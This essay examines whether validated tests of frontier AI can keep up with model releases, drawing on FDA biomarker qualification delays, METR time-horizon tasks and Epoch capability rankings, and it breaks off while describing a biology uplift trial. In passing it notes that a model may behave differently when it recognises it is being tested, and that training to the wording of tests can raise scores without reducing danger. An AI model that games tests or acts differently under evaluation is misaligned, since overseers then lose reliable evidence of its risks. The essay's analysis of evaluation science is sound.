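# Can validated evaluation methods keep pace with frontier AI releases?

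## The argument that validation is too slow for frontier AI

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available at a given time. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test them for dangerous abilities, and some people want a regulator to see convincing results before a model goes on sale. But regulators need years to establish a test they can trust, and newer models soon surpass a frontier model.

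Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model can break into computer systems without human help. It writes a test, tries it on the leading models, and then spends three years gathering the evidence needed to justify relying on the scores. Suppose also that the developer of the best model releases a better one every two months, so it is releasing its eighteenth replacement when the agency finishes. The test is useless by then if the evidence covers only the models the agency started with, but if the evidence also covers the eighteenth replacement, the agency has a working test after a slow start.

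The dispute continues in Washington. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke of an executive order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. The White House later appeared to soften that position. In October 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for the same kind of approval system, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) lists several earlier proposals, including one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made to the US Senate to require models to pass specific tests before deployment.

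### The terms of the dispute

The FDA defines regulatory science as the development of new tools, standards and approaches for assessing the safety, efficacy, quality and performance of regulated products. As recently as 2011, the Institute of Medicine's *Defining Regulatory Science* noted that no US regulatory agency had yet issued a definition.

Tong, a scientist at the FDA's toxicology research centre, gives one example in slides that present his personal views. His centre built DeepDILI, a program for judging drugs by predicting whether they will injure the liver. The developers trained it on 753 drugs that the FDA approved before 1997 and tested it on 249 approved later. It was right about 70% of the time on the later drugs. For comparison, Tong cites a survey in which rat studies were right less than half the time.

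An evaluation is a procedure for testing an AI system. It includes the tasks, the testing conditions, the scoring and the claim based on the score. The agency's evaluation might give the model a hundred programs with known security holes, a set of hacking tools and a time limit. It would also include a rule for what counts as a break-in and the claim "this model can (or cannot) break into systems unaided".

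An evaluation's construct is the capability or tendency it is meant to measure. Here the construct is skill at breaking into systems, and the score is only an indicator of that skill. Constructs are often harder to define than this one. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses "misinformation" as an example. A tester can check factual accuracy from a model's output alone, but finding out whether people believe a false statement requires studies with human subjects, and finding out how it spreads requires research on the wider systems around the model.

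Validation means gathering evidence that a method supports a stated claim, for a stated use and range of systems. The agency might compare the method's scores with how the same models perform against realistic company networks, and repeat the comparison for models from several developers. Verification is a shorter check that a validated method still works in a particular case, such as a new model. For the eighteenth replacement, the agency would confirm that the model can operate the tools it receives, that the automatic scoring still agrees with human experts, and that the model's training data did not include the answers.

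Context of use is the stated purpose and limits within which people may rely on a method's results. Tong contrasts predicting a drug's safety to support an application for human trials with predicting it to help chemists look for candidates. According to R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance*, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 likewise ties the assessment of an AI model that supplies evidence about drugs to its specific context of use. General-purpose systems make this harder. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes a medical summit report which warns that some AI tools can do so many tasks that they "seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework". A frontier model has no single intended use, but an evaluation of it can still have one, such as "to inform the decision whether to give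 this model unsupervised internet access".

### Four premises and a conclusion

No single author seems to state the whole argument that validation is too slow. Reconstructed from pieces that different people supply, it runs like this:

1. (Slow validation) Validating a method to a regulatory standard takes years.
2. (Fast replacement) Developers replace frontier models within months.
3. (No carry-over) Validation does not carry over to later models, or the test saturates before they arrive, meaning that the top models all score near its ceiling and it can no longer tell them apart.
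4. (No claim without validation) A method without current validation cannot support a safety claim.

Therefore, validated methods will always arrive too late.

Most of the public debate is about two premises, that validation is slow and that models are replaced quickly. The conclusion does not follow from these, even with the fourth premise added. In drug regulation, every new molecule is a new product, but regulators do not invent a new way of detecting liver damage for each one. They reuse measurements that took a long time to establish. If AI evaluations worked like that, the three years in the agency's case would be needed only once. Models released during those years would go without a validated test, and later ones would need only verification.

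Let *V* be the time that validation takes. Let *H* be the time, counted from the start of validation, during which newly released models still fall within the range that the evidence covers and the test can still tell them apart. The method then stays useful for *H* − *V* after validation ends. If *V* is 36 months and *H* is 60, that is 24 months, enough for twelve models at one every two months. If *H* is only 30 months, validation ends too late for the method to be useful. The conclusion holds only if *H* is no greater than *V* for every method that anyone could build, which is the claim made in premise 3.

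That condition does not include the interval between releases. Developers could release a model every week, and a method would still apply to all of them as long as they stayed within its range. Release speed still matters, because verification has to finish before the next model arrives and because frequent releases shorten *H* if each one brings a large jump in capability. The quantity to measure is therefore how much models change over the life of a method, and a count of releases is a poor proxy for it. A single method that remains applicable after its validation is finished would refute the claim that validation is always too late. The weaker claim that it is usually too late might still be true, and that would be bad enough for a regulator.

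"No carry-over" can mean two different failures. The first is that the old evidence stops applying, for example because a later model finds a kind of break-in that the scoring rule does not recognise, or behaves differently because it can tell that it is being tested. The second is that the test still measures the same thing but has become too easy, so that three successive models score 97, 98 and 99 out of 100.

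The main replies differ on this point. People who would validate methods instead of individual models argue that the evidence continues to apply, at least for methods with a well-chosen range. People who would update test suites continuously on a common scale accept that any fixed set of questions eventually becomes too easy, but argue that the method can remain usable if harder questions are added and the new scores are linked to the old. Someone would still have to show that the harder questions measure the same construct.

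Premise 4 is open to attack too. Taken literally, it would also leave a regulator without grounds to hold a model back, since "too dangerous to release" is a safety claim like any other. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wants any restriction on a frontier model to rest on publicly available reasoning that is open to scientific critique, which is a demand for evidence from those who would restrict a model. People who would decide before validation is complete reject the premise as stated. An unvalidated test can support some narrow claims. If a model is observed breaking into a realistic network even once, it is able to do so, though a failure to break in would be much weaker evidence that it can't.

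A regulator with the power to hold back releases could also get around premise 2 by making the eighteenth replacement wait for the test. This is roughly what Hinton asks for. The test would then be ready before the model's release, but the release would be delayed.

### Who holds what

Most critics of an "FDA for AI" have in mind a model that is released late. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written after Hassett's remarks, compares the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug needs with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model lasts, and asks "how long the proof takes". Castro makes a similar comparison with aircraft reviews. The analyst Alan Al-Qareh comes closest to the full argument in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, an article on whether such an agency is workable. He argues that a model is out of date in six months, so a technology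 that waits years for a federal licence is obsolete by the time it reaches the public.

These critics supply the first two premises, but their evidence for slow validation is weaker than it looks. The drug figure runs from discovery to registration, and the aircraft figure covers safety reviews. Both measure how long it takes to get one product through the process, often with existing test methods, rather than how long it takes to validate a new method. The critics' conclusion also differs from that of the reconstructed argument. Al-Qareh argues that the product becomes obsolete, not the test. Not all of the critics think testing is futile. Castro wants Congress to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, and the question about proof comes from an essay that supports voluntary testing and standards development.

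I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, accepts the point about speed for medical AI but doesn't draw the critics' conclusion. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), he calls the full FDA process "prohibitively slow" in many cases for people used to Silicon Valley's pace. He adds that many of these tools, if they perform badly, put the public at greater risk than the average medical device does. He also gives a reason to think validation results may not carry over even when the model stays the same. The performance of medical AI depends heavily on how a hospital implements it, whereas doctors can largely describe in advance how patients differ in their response to aspirin.

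AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, but argues that FDA-style validation translates best to finished applications, where someone can say what the product is for. For base models, it sees "potentially intractable challenges", such as identifying every possible harm in advance. More time would not obviously solve these problems, because they concern what a test could cover at all.

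Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give the most careful version of this doubt in *An FDA for AI?*. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may proceed. They argue that drug approval depends on conditions people tend to forget. The regulator can identify what it regulates (a molecule), knows which firms make it, can see that testing is taking place, and has methods for measuring risks that doctors already understand.

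Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Further training can change a model's risks after approval, as can software that others build around it. Conversely, a new model with nearly the same design and data as an old one might not count as new. This matters for premise 2, because counting replacements requires deciding what a replacement is. It matters even more for premise 3. Carpenter and Ezell point out that when evidence changes the risk estimate for one system, regulators have to know how far the finding applies to others, and that this gets harder as systems grow more varied.

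The obstacles they rank highest, above speed, are enforcement and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks in AI evaluation. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, tends to explore dangers that people have already imagined. They compare it with the stress tests that financial institutions went through before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A validation programme could make the same mistake whether it took three weeks or three years.

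They expect standardised evaluation frameworks to take "considerable time" and note that drug approval took the better part of a century to evolve, but they say their doubts are not an "impossibility result". Their own history of drug approval includes a quicker route. In some fields, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as tumour growth that stand in for survival and are available sooner. Researchers still argue over the merits of this practice, but it shows that how long a regulator needs to get an answer depends partly on what it agrees to measure.

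Weidinger and colleagues, a group drawn from universities and AI companies, complain that the field rapidly builds static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, while expecting them to lose most of their value within a few months. This description of current practice is close to the saturation half of premise 3. They treat the pattern as a sign of an immature field, and want it to have what other sciences have: explicit theories of what is being measured, instruments that give consistent and generalisable results, and institutions that fund the work.

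Their historical examples also weaken premise 1 as worded. Disagreements between thermometers led to better thermometers and, in time, to a better understanding of temperature. European regulators widened the idea of a car's "crashworthiness" to include pedestrians and cyclists. In both cases validation continued after use began, so "takes years" doesn't specify what must be completed in that time. An AI regulator could likewise rely on a method for a narrow claim early on and widen the claim as evidence came in.

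The histories of thermometers and cars may offer limited reassurance, because neither changed every few months. Weidinger and colleagues do not argue that refinement can keep up with frontier releases. They write that for many questions about real-world performance and safety there are "simply no valid, reliable evaluations available yet". For those questions, nobody can yet measure how long a validated method would last.

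## How long validation takes and where the time goes

The critics' figures for drugs and aircraft measure how long product approval takes. The FDA also has a programme for approving methods, and its timings are a fairer test of the premise that validation takes years.

The methods are biomarkers, measurable signs of what is happening in the body, such as bone density or the level of an enzyme in the blood. The FDA started the Biomarker Qualification Program in 2007, and Congress gave it a formal structure in 2016. An applicant asks the agency to "qualify" a biomarker for a stated context of use. If the FDA agrees, any drug developer can rely on the biomarker for that purpose without proving its worth again.

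### Eleven biomarkers in eighteen years

Applicants go through three stages. They start with a letter of intent, which briefly describes the biomarker, the need for it and the proposed context of use. Next they submit a qualification plan, which covers the data they have, the gaps in it and the studies that would fill those gaps. Finally they submit a full qualification package with the results. The FDA has to accept each submission before it will consider the next.

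Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, used the FDA's public database to calculate how long biomarker qualification takes. They work at Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants dedicated funding for the programme. By July 2025 the FDA had accepted 61 projects and qualified eight biomarkers, seven of them before the 2016 law and the last in 2018. About half of the accepted projects had got no further than the letter of intent. The table compares the paper's median times with the targets in the FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020).

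| Step | FDA target | Median time | Projects timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 3 months | 6 months | 43 |
| Applicant writes the qualification plan | none | 32 months | 16 |
| FDA reviews the plan | 6 months | 14 months | 13 |
| Applicant carries out the plan and assembles the package | none | unknown | – |
| FDA reviews the package | 10 months | unknown | – |

The last two medians are unknown because the database gives only a final date for the biomarkers that reached qualification. The three known medians sum to 52 months, which is only a rough total because they come from different sets of projects. At that point, the applicant has only an approved plan for gathering the remaining evidence.

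Some of these numbers differ between sources. The FDA's target for reviewing a plan is six months, but Collins and colleagues describe the 14-month review as seven months over target, and their own summary, Friends of Cancer Research's *The Biomarker Qualification Program*, gives the target as both six and seven months. The summary also gives 31 months as the time to write a plan, but Pagliarulo (2025), in *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform*, specifies that this is the median for projects other than surrogate endpoints. The median for surrogate endpoints was 47 months, based on only four projects.

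The comparison with the targets is also a little unfair to the FDA. Collins and colleagues counted from the day the applicant submitted a document, whereas the FDA starts counting only after checking that the document is complete, and it sets no time limit for that check. By its own count, the FDA sometimes meets its targets. According to its *Qualification Plan Determination* (2020), the agency declared the plan for a liver marker called GLDH ready for review on 14 November 2019 and issued its decision on 13 May 2020, one day short of six months later.

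The 32-month figure for writing a plan leaves out every project that has not yet submitted one, so the typical wait is probably longer. But the figure also includes some time that the FDA spent reading earlier versions, because Collins and colleagues used the date of the last submission when the FDA turned down a plan and the applicant tried again.

The FDA then qualified three biomarkers in the last two months of 2025, which brought the total to 11:

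- GLDH, on 12 November. The FDA had received the full package on 2 December 2023, according to FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), so the last stage alone took 23 months.
- AIM-NASH, on 8 December. This is software that helps pathologists score liver biopsies, and the FDA (2025) describes it as the first AI drug development tool it has qualified. The process took five years, according to the trade-press report Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*.
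- Bone density as a surrogate endpoint for fractures, on 19 December, 12 years after a group of academics set out to validate it.

Premise 1 is true of this programme. Whether it is true of AI evaluations depends on what took up the years. The work has four parts: defining the claim, producing evidence, waiting for real-world outcomes, and institutional review. The FDA's stages don't match these parts exactly, because applicants usually do some of the first two while writing a plan.

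### Defining the claim

The FDA qualifies a biomarker for a very specific use. Doctors usually look for liver damage by measuring an enzyme called ALT, but damaged muscle also raises ALT, so a patient with muscular dystrophy can have a high reading without liver damage. The FDA qualified GLDH for use alongside ALT and other standard markers to detect liver injury caused by drugs, particularly in patients like these. The qualified use for bone density is even narrower, covering the percentage change in density at the hip after 24 months in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of a fracture.

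Finding a claim that is both useful and provable takes work, and the FDA expects the context of use to change along the way. AI evaluators have to do the same work and can't automate it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The result depends on which tasks are in the test. Almost a year after publishing the first version of the method, METR wrote in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that revising its tasks had shown how important it was to define the range of tasks over which it wanted to measure performance.

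Defining a claim is mostly argument and pilot work. It doesn't have to take years, though it can if nobody is in charge.

### Producing evidence

Bone density should have been easy to validate. Doctors have measured it routinely since the 1980s, and almost every osteoporosis trial records it. The academics who set out to validate it in 2013, in a project called SABRE, could pool existing trials to check whether drugs that raised bone density also prevented fractures, without scanning any new patients.

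Gathering and analysing the data took until 2018, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a case study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The trial results were scattered across companies, and some had changed owners in mergers, so the team had to find out who held them before negotiating for access. It collected data on 160,000 patients in 52 randomised trials from about 15 companies, according to UCSF, where Dennis Black, one of the project's leaders, works. The project spent roughly $2 million over more than a decade, whereas a single late-stage osteoporosis trial often costs more than $500 million. Black told IFP that more staff to handle the data would have sped up the work.

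Most of these obstacles don't apply to testing AI models. Testers don't have to recruit a model or get its consent, and they can run many copies at once. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. At that rate, its current suite of 228 tasks requires about 1,800 runs per model. How quickly those runs finish depends mainly on the computing budget.

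Outside testers can't run a revised evaluation on a model that its developer has withdrawn. When METR revised its suite, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others had been too weak to affect the trend, but some were no longer publicly available. Developers could fix the access problem by keeping old models available to evaluators.

The slow part of gathering evidence is the work people have to do. They have to write and check the tasks, and the first attempt is often wrong. METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its earlier suite and changed another 53, which together make up 40% of the total. It usually did so because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get the marks without doing the work.

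People also have to do the tasks, because the time horizon scale consists of human completion times. If METR lists a task at five hours but skilled people take ten, a model that completes it looks weaker than it is. METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tasks without reliable measured times are given experts' estimates or the times from METR's own quality checks. Measured times are therefore scarcest at the top of the scale, where the newest models are. METR's published ranges are already wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the January 2026 table, the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate. The ranges also don't directly allow for mistakes in the human times, since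 METR calculates the ranges by resampling tasks and runs.

Getting three successful human attempts at each of the 26 long METR tasks that lack a measured time would take 624 hours if each attempt took eight hours. That is about 16 weeks for one person, or two weeks for eight people. The real figure would be higher, because some tasks take much longer than eight hours, some attempts fail, and people with the right skills are expensive and busy. Even so, money and recruitment are bigger obstacles than time. That changes as models improve, because once the tasks worth testing take a skilled person a month, measuring a human time for any one of them will take at least a month, whatever the budget.

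### Waiting for real-world outcomes

Waiting for outcomes is the part of drug validation that more money can't speed up. The FDA (2025) says that osteoporosis trials that count fractures can take two to five years, because researchers have to wait for people to break bones. SABRE avoided this wait only because it used data from trials that others had already run.

Skipping this part and trusting the measurement is risky, as researchers had already learned with bone density. In the 1990s, a major trial found that fluoride made patients' bones denser but did not reduce fractures. The fluoride had changed the chemistry of the bone and made it more brittle. Other osteoporosis drugs work through the cells that break down and rebuild bone, and for those the link between density and fractures held up well when SABRE tested it. Nobody could have distinguished these drugs from fluoride by density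 readings alone.

Some claims about an AI model can be tested quickly, while others require evidence about how people behave. Testers can build a realistic company network and find out the same week whether a model can break into it. To show that releasing the model would lead to more successful attacks on companies, they need to know what attackers would do with it, how well defenders would respond, and whether attackers already had equally good tools. Such studies can go only as fast as the people in them. A trial of whether a model helps novices do laboratory biology, for example, has to wait for the novices to finish their lab work.

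For the worst harms, such as catastrophic misuse, waiting for outcomes to validate a test would defeat its purpose. Regulators will have to use stand-ins like controlled trials and minor incidents, and accept some risk that, as with fluoride, the stand-in improves while the real outcome does not. This could happen if a developer trained a model to refuse dangerous requests phrased like those in the test. The score would improve, but people who phrased their requests differently would pose the same danger as before.

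AI evaluators can't easily copy SABRE's shortcut either, because they would need old scores matched with records of how the same models later behaved in use.

### Institutional review

The FDA's three review targets add up to 19 months, so an applicant could wait that long even if it prepared every document immediately and the agency met every target. The agency often misses them. SABRE submitted its full package in November 2023, according to the bone research society that supported the project (ASBMR, 2023). The following March, the FDA promised a ruling within ten months (ASBMR, 2024), but it took 21. Letters of intent also took longer to review after the FDA published its targets. Collins and colleagues found a median review of 5.1 months for letters submitted before the 2020 guidance and 13.4 months for the 12 submitted after it.

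The European Medicines Agency adopted its opinion on the AIM-NASH software on 27 February 2025, four months after its working party agreed a draft (*Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology*, 2025). The FDA's decision came more than nine months after the EMA's.

It is hard to say how much of the time applicants take is due to the FDA. The FDA says that the gaps between stages are largely under the applicant's control. Michael Montalto, who helped to take AIM-NASH through the process, told Pink Sheet that the programme's lack of dedicated staff led to long gaps between stages, and that his side did not really understand what the agency would accept as validation. Both could be right, because applicants choose when to submit but have good reason to wait if they don't know what evidence will be enough.

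An AI regulator could have the same trouble. Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at the FDA, said that the agency often lacked the mix of expertise it needed, and that submissions with an AI component might go to its medical device centre and then back to the drug centre. But AI evaluation doesn't inherently require a 14-month review, and a regulator with enough suitable staff could read the evidence as it came in.

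### Is the FDA programme a fair test?

This programme seems unusually slow and neglected, so it is probably a poor basis for judging validation in general. It has no dedicated funding, and Congress set no deadlines for it. FDA representatives told a meeting in December 2025 that reviews stall when staff shortages make experts from other divisions unavailable. The FDA and industry have since agreed draft terms on the programme in their negotiations over the fees that drug companies pay, but the published minutes contain no details.

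The programme is also optional, and many companies instead persuade the FDA to accept a biomarker for a single drug. In July 2025 the FDA let a small company, Entera Bio, use bone density as the endpoint in its final trials, five months before the agency qualified bone density for everyone. The small number of qualifications therefore understates how often the FDA accepts a new measurement. Qualification times may also misrepresent how long acceptance takes, because companies in a hurry have reason to seek acceptance for a single drug instead.

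The FDA's programme for measures of how patients feel and function also has delays. Pagliarulo cites researchers at the drug company Genentech who found that the FDA was behind schedule on about half of the projects they examined. The delay with bone density is therefore less likely to be just bad luck. But both programmes are run by the same agency, with the same three stages and targets, so they provide little evidence about other regulators.

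The objection does not explain all of the delay. SABRE had been running for five years before it sent the FDA a letter of intent, and a better-funded FDA would not have found the missing datasets. Duke-Margolis' *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a policy roadmap from July 2026, reports that industry also sees data ownership, legal agreements and patient consent as constraints outside the agency's direct control. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) attributes the small number of qualifications to both the difficulty of the science and the programme's design. Its point about the science is somewhat more credible because the group and the drug companies in its working group are campaigning to change the design.

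METR's shortage of measurements of how long people take to complete its tasks is better evidence that some of the delay would remain even with a well-run regulator. METR did not need an agency's permission to revise its task suite, yet most of the long tasks still had no measured human time when the new version came out.

### Which delays are inherent

Bone density took 12 years to validate, and nearly all of that time seems to have been administrative. The scan and fracture data already existed, and the years went on tracking it down, negotiating for it, raising small grants and waiting for the FDA. IFP reasons that if an established measurement took this long, a new one could take several decades under the current system, since someone would first have to generate the data. That seems too pessimistic, because SABRE was the first project to take a surrogate endpoint through the process,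 and academics ran it alongside their other jobs. AIM-NASH took five years, although it had the easier task of helping pathologists with scoring they already did.

The inherent delays in validating AI evaluations are the time people need to do the tasks and, for claims about harm, the time it takes to observe what happens when people use the model. A regulator can shorten but not remove the time it takes to agree on the claim and check the tasks. Delays from review queues, missing funds, withdrawn models and unclear standards of evidence are administrative. To reduce these delays, Friends of Cancer Research supports qualifying biomarkers in tiers as evidence accumulates, and Fakhouri suggests approving the measurement separately from its medical meaning.

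By this division, the agency that spent three years validating its hacking test probably didn't need that long. Adding up the inherent parts gives an estimate of months for a narrow claim about what a model can do on a realistic network, with tasks that take a skilled person days at most. This assumes the money and experts are available from the start. For a claim about how much harm a model would do in the world, years is a reasonable guess even for a well-run regulator. Premise 1 is therefore much stronger for the claims that matter most to the public than for the ones evaluators usually test.

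Administrative delay can still do lasting damage by discouraging people from starting. Montalto said that the diagnostic and platform companies that make drug development tools have little incentive to take one through qualification, because the process is so slow and technology changes so fast that the tool may have no market after five years. The developer of a test for frontier models would have even more reason to worry about losing its market.

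## How quickly frontier models are replaced

How soon a test becomes outdated depends on what counts as a new model. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released eight models between them in ten days of November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a list compiled from the companies' announcements. By then, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released 44 major models since the start of the year, about one a week, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article.

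No regulator could keep up if each of the 44 releases needed its own validation, but most of them do not replace the best model. Some are lightweight models for routine work, and two of the eight November releases are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

### What counts as a new model

"A new model" can refer to any of four changes. A company can release a model that beats every earlier one or make a routine update to a model it already sells. It can also keep the same model but change its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work, or the safeguards that block dangerous requests. Any of these changes can make an old test result out of date, but a regulator can replace the result by running the test again. A change that makes the test method itself unreliable is a bigger worry, because running the test again would not fix it.

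A new top model is the most likely to undermine a test's validation, either because it behaves in a way that the evidence didn't cover or because the test is too easy for it. If the model is only slightly better than the one before it, the agency probably needs only verification.

Routine updates usually need only verification too, but the label "routine" is unreliable. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Alibaba released its Qwen3 model in April 2025 and updated it in July. The original scores 139.6, and the reasoning version of the update scores 145.0. GPT-5 Pro took the overall lead from GPT-5 that October by half a point. The margins of error are several points wide, so these comparisons are rough. Even so, a regulator that revalidated its test for every new leader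 but not for updates would probably have been wrong both to revalidate for GPT-5 Pro and to skip revalidation for the Qwen3 update.

A changed harness can raise a model's score considerably, even without a new release, because customers can build their own. It could also undo a validation if the evidence depended on which tools the model had. Suppose the agency validated its hacking test on models without web access, and a new harness lets the model search the web. The model might then find a published solution, and a high score would no longer be evidence of hacking skill.

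Whether a changed safeguard calls for a new test result depends on what the result is meant to show. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 alongside Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is restricted to approved customers. To find out what the underlying model can do, the agency can test it with the safeguards off and use one result for both products. To find out what a member of the public can get the product to do, it needs a separate result for Fable, and a new one each time Anthropic adjusts the safeguards. These adjustments can be large; Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 did. The test method would usually still work after an adjustment, unless a safeguard had learned to recognise the wording of the test.

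### How often the lead changes

Premise 2 is strongest for new top models. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026. The median model among these 17 led for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

At that rate, the 31 months that biomarker applicants typically took to write a plan would span about 19 leaders. (Strictly, this calculation needs the mean rather than the median. The 16 completed leads ran for 784 days in total, which gives a mean of 49 days, so the answer is the same.)

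Some of these changes are tiny. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks and models. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In the table Epoch published with its count, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again, 161.3 to 161.0, and Epoch treats it as the leader throughout.

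The lead was still changing in November 2026, at least on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The autumn's releases show no sign that the pace is slowing, though developers can choose to pause.

The size of the changes matters more than their number. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. Over 31 months that comes to 32 points, which is the difference between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 Pro. The paper also compares four pairs of models one major generation apart, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, and finds an average difference of about 12 points. By that measure, 19 changes of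 leader amount to between two and three generations. That is still a lot for one method to cover, but it is much more feasible than revalidating the method 19 times.

Half of the leading models lost first place in less than about seven weeks, so verification that took seven weeks would come too late to describe the best available model in half of the cases. The results would still be useful to people who keep using the older model. Anthropic has said that it won't retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027, and the model could lose the lead many months before then.

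### How far published research trails the frontier

Gringras and Salahshoor wanted to know how well academic research keeps up. They searched OpenAlex, a public index of research, for papers on language models dated January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to screen the 112,303 results. That left 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For each paper they calculated:

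gap = score of the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests − score of the best model that they tested

Gringras and Salahshoor could compare the models in 12,668 papers with the frontier, using scores from Epoch's index. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about ten months of progress at the frontier's pace, and the gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Since the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, the models in the papers must have improved by roughly 8 points a year, about two-thirds as fast. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a review of 11,628 medical papers, which found a growing lag between the release of the newest model a paper names and the paper's publication.

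The 10.45 figure depends heavily on a guess. Among the papers whose full text they could read, only 18.4% gave the date of testing. For all other papers, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. An earlier test date means comparing the paper's model with an older and weaker frontier, so the gap shrinks as the assumed delay grows:

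| Assumed delay between testing and publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

In the 746 papers that state a date and test a model that has a score, the median gap is 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. This equals three to four months of frontier progress. At least a quarter of these papers tested a model as good as any then available.

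The 746 papers are not a random sample. Medical papers give a test date far more often than coding papers do, and researchers who record the date may also take more care in choosing a model. But the papers' median is so close to the figure for a 365-day delay that the true delay may often be nearer to a year than to six months. The finding that the gap is growing is safer, since the growth stayed positive under every delay that Gringras and Salahshoor tried and on two other capability scales, though its exact size is less certain.

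The gap also excludes publication delay. It compares models on the day of testing, so if the testing date is right, a paper that waits two years for a journal has the same gap as one published the next day. The gap comes from choosing an older or weaker model.

The weaker model is often just the cheaper one. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers that tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was available and the two had come out within 90 days of each other, as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o did. The median difference was 12.63 points, but it depends heavily on the release date used for GPT-4. In 2,588 of the papers the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the analysis are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which would put the pair outside the 90-day limit and lower the median to 8.54. Many papers also say only "ChatGPT", which Gringras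 and Salahshoor generally took to mean GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They don't estimate how much of the overall gap comes from cost, limited access or delay. A bigger testing budget would address the part due to cost, even if validation got no faster.

The 14.84-point figure in the table is probably the most useful one for a regulator who wants to rely on published research. It assumes no delay, which for most papers means measuring the gap on the day of publication, so it requires no guess about when testing took place. By this measure, when a typical paper comes out, the best model in it is about 14 months of progress behind the frontier.

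Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a study's findings aren't wrong just because the models it tested are behind the frontier. They did not rerun any of the studies on newer models, so they can't say how many results would change. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Many researchers therefore seem to assume, contrary to premise 3, that their results carry over to other models, and they seldom have evidence for this.

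Academic papers on medicine or law are also a poor guide to how fast a regulator could work, because developers and government institutes can test a model before its release, without waiting for a journal to publish the results. *Frontier Lag* describes what happens when nobody is responsible for keeping the evidence current.

### A strong trial of mid-2025 models

Some questions take months to answer even when researchers start with the best models available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers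 that screen for dangerous requests.

The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

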